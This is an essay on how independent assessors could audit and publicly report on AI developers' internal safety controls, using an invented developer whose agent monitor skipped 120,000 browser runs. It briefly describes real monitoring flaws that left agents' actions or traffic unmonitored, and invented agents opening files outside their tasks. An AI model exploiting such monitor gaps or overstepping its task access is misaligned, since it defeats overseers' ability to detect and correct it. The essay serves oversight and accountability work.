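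However, Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. OpenAI's worst known incidents in 2026 happened during internal testing, so this restriction could hide the results that the public most needs. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disagreements to it. That gives some protection, but the public would have to trust the committee to act.

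Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This would apply, for example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for two weeks in August. Requiring corroboration is reasonable, since an accountant wouldn't rely on one employee's word either, but Apollo could look for it only in records that OpenAI had agreed to share. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can still say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

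Mother Jones argues that an independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI so much say over what assessors examine, or let it set different terms for each assessor. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI answers that the industry has no standards for embedded assessments yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Starting with a pilot is sensible, but Altman had promised employee-like access, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

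### Should accredited audit firms do the work?

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited assurance services, including for AI. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) argues that the White House Accord has a large loophole because it doesn't define who may carry out an assessment or what independence requires. These definitions are needed soon because the signatories agreed to hire their auditors by the end of December.

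Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent quality reviews. Someone who helped design a control shouldn't judge it. These rules are sound, even though Schellman would profit if developers had to hire firms like it. Most AI evaluators don't yet work under rules this formal.

The record of accredited firms is a better reason for doubt. US inspectors have found serious deficiencies in many company audits, and large accounting firms declined to give assurance about how YouTube's and TikTok's algorithms worked. Accreditation can show that a firm follows certain procedures, but a firm that follows them carefully may still be unable to tell whether a model is hiding something. Desai accepts that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess everything.

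Brundage and colleagues suggest combining the two, with a lead auditor who hires specialists for parts of the work. For example, an accounting firm could trace a sample of agent runs through a year of logs while METR tried to get past the monitor.

The AICPA and a company called AIUC have begun to sell a joint offering. According to Desai, it pairs a SOC 2 examination with a certification for AI agents that includes technical tests every three months. These tests are much more frequent than a yearly audit, though a short outage could still fall between two of them.

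## What could a public period report contain, and what may be withheld?

Most parts of a public period report already exist in accounting standards, the EU code and proposals from AI researchers. The illustration below combines them for Larkfield, an invented developer.

Larkfield's report covers the 181 days from 1 January to 30 June 2027. Larkfield's staff start about 40,000 AI agent runs a day inside the company. On 15 April, the company replaced its model, Lark 3, with Lark 4 and gave the agents a web browser for the first time.

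| Part of the report | Larkfield's entry (invented) | Where the part comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Dates and scope | 1 January to 30 June 2027; leaves out training runs because Larkfield refused access to them | SOC 2 Type 2 for the dates; Brundage and colleagues for listing what the assessor left out and why |
| Models and versions | Lark 3 until 14 April; Lark 4 from 15 April | Model reports under the EU code |
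| Controls and criteria | Agent monitor, biological-weapons filter, release rule, and staff review of serious alerts within 24 hours, each with a target that Larkfield set before January | SOC 2; Brundage and colleagues for criteria fixed in advance |
| Tests and results | Filter: ran on all 181 days, and two experts failed to get past it in 120 hours. Release rule: staff followed it for the one release. Alerts: staff reviewed 59 of 60 sampled alerts on time. Monitor: see its own entry | SOC 2 Type 2; OpenAI's playbook for stating which safeguards the testers faced and how much effort they made |
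| Exceptions | A gap in the monitor from 15 April to 4 May; one alert that waited 31 hours | ISAE 3402 |
| Changes | Higher blocking threshold for the filter, 2 March; new model and browser, 15 April | ISAE 3402 and the EU code |
| Incidents | Agents opened files outside their tasks between 22 and 29 April; Larkfield learned of this on 6 May | Illinois's incident reports, with the date of discovery added |
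| Repairs still open | The release rule doesn't yet require new test cases when agents get a new tool; due 31 July | Charnock and colleagues |
| Management's signed claim | The chief executive confirms that the controls worked as described, apart from the listed exceptions | SOC 2; Apollo Research's proposal that assessors verify or falsify a developer's claims |
| Assessor's conclusion | The conclusion, its level of assurance, the reasons and any reservations | SOC 2; Brundage and colleagues |

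*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that a report also include the strongest counterarguments to its own safety conclusions. In Larkfield's case, one counterargument might be that the assessor took all the planted harmful cases from past incidents, so the monitor could still miss an agent that hid its actions in a new way.

Brundage and colleagues also want reports to include the developer's objections, where appropriate, so readers can see how the auditor dealt with them. This would have helped readers of the report on the Hugging Face breach. METR and Redwood edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI, according to The Indian Express. The two groups said the published version leaves out nothing else important to their conclusions, but readers can't compare the drafts.

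### One control in full

| Item | Larkfield's entry for the agent monitor (invented) |
|---|---|
| Control | Software reviews every internal agent run within an hour and flags harmful actions |
| Criteria | The monitor reviews at least 99.9% of runs each day and catches at least 90% of planted harmful cases with each model |
| Tests | The assessor compared the servers' count of runs with the monitor's count for all 181 days, and planted 200 harmful cases with each model |
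| Results | Coverage met the target on 161 days and was 85% on the other 20. The monitor caught 186 of 200 cases with Lark 3 (93%) and 184 of 200 with Lark 4 (92%) |
| Exception | From 15 April to 4 May, the monitor skipped every run that used the web browser |
| Cause | The monitor couldn't read the browser's records. Staff had retested it before the release, but only on old cases from Lark 3, which had no browser |
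| Discovery | 3 May, when an engineer made the monthly comparison of the two counts |
| Exposure | About 6,000 runs a day, or 120,000 in total |
| Later review | On 6 May the repaired monitor checked saved records of 118,800 of the skipped runs. Staff confirmed three harmful actions. A routine clean-up had already deleted the other 1,200 records |
| Repair | Engineers fixed the monitor at the start of 5 May. Larkfield now compares the counts every day |
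| Retest | On 12 May the assessor planted the 200 Lark 4 cases in browser runs. Coverage met the target on all 57 days from 5 May to 30 June |

The monitor reviewed 98.3% of runs over the whole period. That average is accurate but unhelpful to anyone worried about the browser, because the monitor reviewed no browser runs for 20 days.

The later review reduces the worry but doesn't remove it. If the monitor catches about 92% of harmful actions, it may have missed a fourth. Nobody can check the 1,200 deleted records. The control was also supposed to find harmful actions within an hour, when staff might still have stopped them.

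The retest isn't conclusive either. With 200 planted cases, the true detection rate for similar cases is probably between 87% and 95%, so it could be slightly below the target.

Staff followed the release rule when they retested the monitor, but the rule was badly designed because it let them use test cases unrelated to the new tool. Larkfield therefore lists the rule under repairs still open instead of exceptions.

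### A plain conclusion and a qualified one

The SOC 2 report on METR's computer platform states its opinion plainly, using the standard phrase "in our opinion, in all material respects". That opinion covers only the design of controls on one date, so the wording below about how a control operated is invented.

With Larkfield's daily target, the assessor would probably write a qualified conclusion:

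> In our opinion, Larkfield's agent monitor operated effectively, in all material respects, from 1 January to 30 June 2027, except that from 15 April to 4 May it did not review internal agent runs that used the web browser.

Now suppose Larkfield's coverage target had been 98% of runs over the whole period. The monitor reviewed 98.3%, so the assessor could write a plain conclusion about the same events:

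> In our opinion, Larkfield's agent monitor operated effectively, in all material respects, from 1 January to 30 June 2027.

Only the target differs, so the report should print it beside the conclusion, and Larkfield should set it before the reporting period starts.

An assessor could also reach the plain conclusion under the daily target by judging the gap immaterial. That judgment would be reasonable if the monitor had skipped 60 runs on one afternoon, but it would be hard to defend for 120,000 runs, three of which contained harmful actions that nobody noticed at the time.

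A public report on AI controls should list the exceptions even when the conclusion is plain. Otherwise, as with a SOC 3 report, readers would never learn about the 20 days.

### Good and bad reasons to withhold

Some details would help attackers, such as the steps for exploiting a flaw at OpenAI that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored (The Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*). The danger usually falls once a flaw is repaired, which can happen quickly. Charnock and colleagues report that METR found a bug that left some agents' calls unmonitored, and that Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. They also describe a flaw in which changing one setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that Anthropic's monitoring ignored it. METR has published both findings. An old flaw can still give attackers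 ideas, which justifies leaving out the exact steps but not the whole failure.

Developers also want to protect trade secrets. According to The Indian Express, outsiders may need information that a company considers crucial intellectual property in order to judge a model's risk. The newspaper describes a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Larkfield could reasonably hide how its monitor works, but it's hard to see what a competitor would gain from learning that the monitor skipped 120,000 runs.

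Personal data is easier to deal with because readers rarely need the customers' files or employees' messages that the saved records might contain. For example, they need to know that the monthly check found the gap, but not which engineer ran it.

Legal liability is the most difficult reason for withholding information, because candour can cost a company money. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues from experience with cyber insurance that companies suppress the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and that there is no reason to expect AI to be different. Charnock and colleagues add that once a developer shares incident reports or board minutes with an evaluator, a court may be able to compel their disclosure. Larkfield's report would give anyone suing the company a dated list of its failures.

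This explains why a developer might want to withhold an exception, but not why readers should accept the omission. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the evaluators' public letter, doesn't list liability as a ground for redaction. Amodei's proposal for Anthropic would let the company redact legally privileged information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. A company could exploit this exemption by having its lawyers commission every investigation and then claiming that the findings were privileged, so the exemption should not cover routine test results.

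Changes to the law could make companies less afraid to report. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests voluntary, anonymised reports to a government database, which would help other developers learn from a failure but wouldn't tell customers whose monitor had failed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supports legal protections (safe harbours) for outside evaluators. Brundage and colleagues agree, but warn against a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also opposes blanket immunity for companies that obtain a certificate. A more limited incentive would be lower penalties for failures that a company finds, reports and repairs itself.

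### How to withhold less

A developer can publish a summary and restrict the full report. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the board, relevant executives and sometimes regulators, and a lightly redacted version to other employees and relevant government bodies. The public would get a summary with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. This statement matters because Larkfield could leave the browser out of a summary in which every sentence was accurate.

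Delaying publication works well for flaws that engineers can repair. In computer security, researchers often give a company a set period to fix a flaw before publishing it. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) argues that a clear disclosure process for AI could protect private information and increase trust, and notes that a government body can act as an intermediary. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for "responsible disclosure periods". A delay needs an end date, since a company could otherwise keep a finding secret by never finishing the repair.

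Totals can replace sensitive details. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends publishing aggregate information and sharing detailed evidence only with affected organisations and authorised reviewers. Larkfield could publish the number of skipped runs and the dates without naming the browser or the record format. But the total has to be specific enough to reveal the failure, so the report should say "one group of 120,000 runs went unreviewed over 20 days" rather than "98.3% of runs reviewed", which would hide it.

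Finally, the assessor can describe what the developer removed and how this limits the conclusions. Two invented notes illustrate the difference this can make:

- "Larkfield removed the name of the tool. This does not affect our conclusion."
- "Larkfield removed the number of runs affected. Readers cannot judge from this version how serious the exception was."

Existing practice is less clear. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI could redact any non-public information in the Hugging Face report except an agreed description of its scope and terms, though the published version explains the significance of the redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* acknowledges that some supporting context is missing but doesn't mark each omission.

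### What do the proposals recommend?

| Proposal | What the public gets | What the developer may remove | Check on removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | A standard summary of scope, assurance level and conclusions | Sensitive details about the company or its systems | The auditor confirms that the summary is fair; an arbitrator or standard-setting body settles disputes |
| Charnock and colleagues | A detailed report at least every quarter, with evidence and unresolved recommendations | Sensitive information, narrowly defined | The assessor keeps editorial control and states whether removals affect the conclusions |
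| AI Evaluator Forum | Findings and evidence, plus the methods, access and terms | Material that threatens intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety | The redaction process has a time limit, and evaluators keep editorial control |
| *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* | A summary | Material that threatens intellectual property or public safety | Regulators hold a report that is as complete as reasonably possible |

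The proposals all treat some secrecy as legitimate but differ on how much evidence the public should see. Under Brundage and colleagues' approach, most readers would have to trust the auditor's judgement. Charnock and colleagues would let readers examine the evidence, but this would mean more work, longer arguments over redactions and perhaps fewer developers willing to take part. Developers' willingness matters for voluntary assessments, but much less where a law such as Illinois's requires an audit.

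Charnock and colleagues compare their preferred report with three weaker options: publishing nothing, a statement that a review took place, or a summary. If Larkfield published only a statement, readers would learn who had visited and when, but nothing about the gap. They might feel reassured, although the assessor could have found serious problems. Some agreements might include an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings while disclosing the purpose and dates of the review. This could persuade a nervous company to take part, but the developer would be most likely to block the findings when they were bad.

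For a developer that changes models every few months, a detailed quarterly report seems better than Larkfield's six-month format. A workable compromise would be to publish exceptions and changes quarterly and the assessor's full conclusion every six months. The developer should also publish its response. Charnock and colleagues want the developer to state which recommendations it will adopt and by when, explain why it rejects any others, and then report on its progress.

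### Do public reports reward companies for not looking?

Larkfield found its gap because an engineer compared two counts. A competitor could have had the same gap, never compared the counts, and published a report with no exceptions. If customers prefer the cleaner report, the competitor benefits from not having checked.

Financial audits make this worry credible, because companies that restated their accounts were more likely to be penalized if they had disclosed weak controls. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer that chooses when to invite an assessor may wait until it expects good results. It might also press the assessor to leave a near miss out of a summary because nobody was harmed.

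Readers can correct for some of this if reports state how thorough the checks were. Suppose one developer checks its monitor on all 181 days and finds gaps on 10, while another checks 18 randomly chosen days and finds a gap on one. The rates are almost the same, at 5.5% and 5.6% of the days checked, even though the first developer reports ten times as many days with gaps. The second developer's result is also weaker evidence, because a sample of 18 days can't rule out gaps on a fifth of all days.

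Developers could still choose tests they expect to pass. Brundage and colleagues suggest setting the questions, measures and pass marks before anyone knows the results, while leaving the auditor free to investigate surprises. They also warn about Goodhart's law, in which people work towards a measure instead of the outcome it was meant to represent. For example, Larkfield's engineers might tune the monitor to the planted cases unless the assessor keeps adding new ones.

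None of this will help much if regulators and customers punish the companies that disclose the most. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every serious harm. Readers should therefore expect a large developer to report some exceptions, and should look closely at the tests if it reports none. Regulators can help by setting a minimum amount of testing and by treating concealed failures more harshly than reported ones.

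### Can a clean report make people too trusting?

A bank might wrongly conclude from a clean report on Larkfield's monitor that Larkfield's models are safe. Even an accurate report wouldn't support that conclusion, because it covers only one control. PwC's clean report on Facebook's privacy controls shows that this danger is real.

Auditors usually respond with a warning. The opinion in METR's SOC 2 report, for example, warns that people can get around controls and that controls may become inadequate when conditions change. The warning is true, but it would fit almost any company, so readers have little reason to pay attention to it. Larkfield's assessor could write something more useful:

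> We would have noticed any day on which the monitor skipped more than 0.1% of internal agent runs. We did not test whether it would catch an agent that recognised our planted cases, and we had no access to training runs.

Labels can also mislead people, as Mother Jones complains in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that a written independence standard can miss important conflicts of interest. He criticises AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, because its employment check overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An assessor who hopes to work for Larkfield has a reason to go easy on it.

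Larkfield's report should therefore disclose these ties, including any talks about employment during the assessment. Charnock and colleagues also suggest cooling-off periods before evaluators join a developer they have assessed. They would rely mainly on disclosure and case-by-case management, because excluding everyone with past connections would leave too few qualified people. Disclosure can't remove an assessor's wish to be invited back, but a multi-year contract would make that wish less important.

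Withholding clean reports wouldn't prevent misplaced trust, because customers would probably rely on the developer's own claims instead. A report that lists the tests, the exceptions and the access the auditor lacked at least gives customers reasons to doubt the report.

Readers also need to know when a conclusion has gone out of date. Brundage and colleagues imagine a public tracker that lists each company's policies, lead auditor and recent audit conclusions, and that an oversight body would update after material changes. If Larkfield replaced Lark 4 on 20 July but did not publish its report until August, the tracker could show from 20 July that nobody had tested the monitor's detection rate with the new model.
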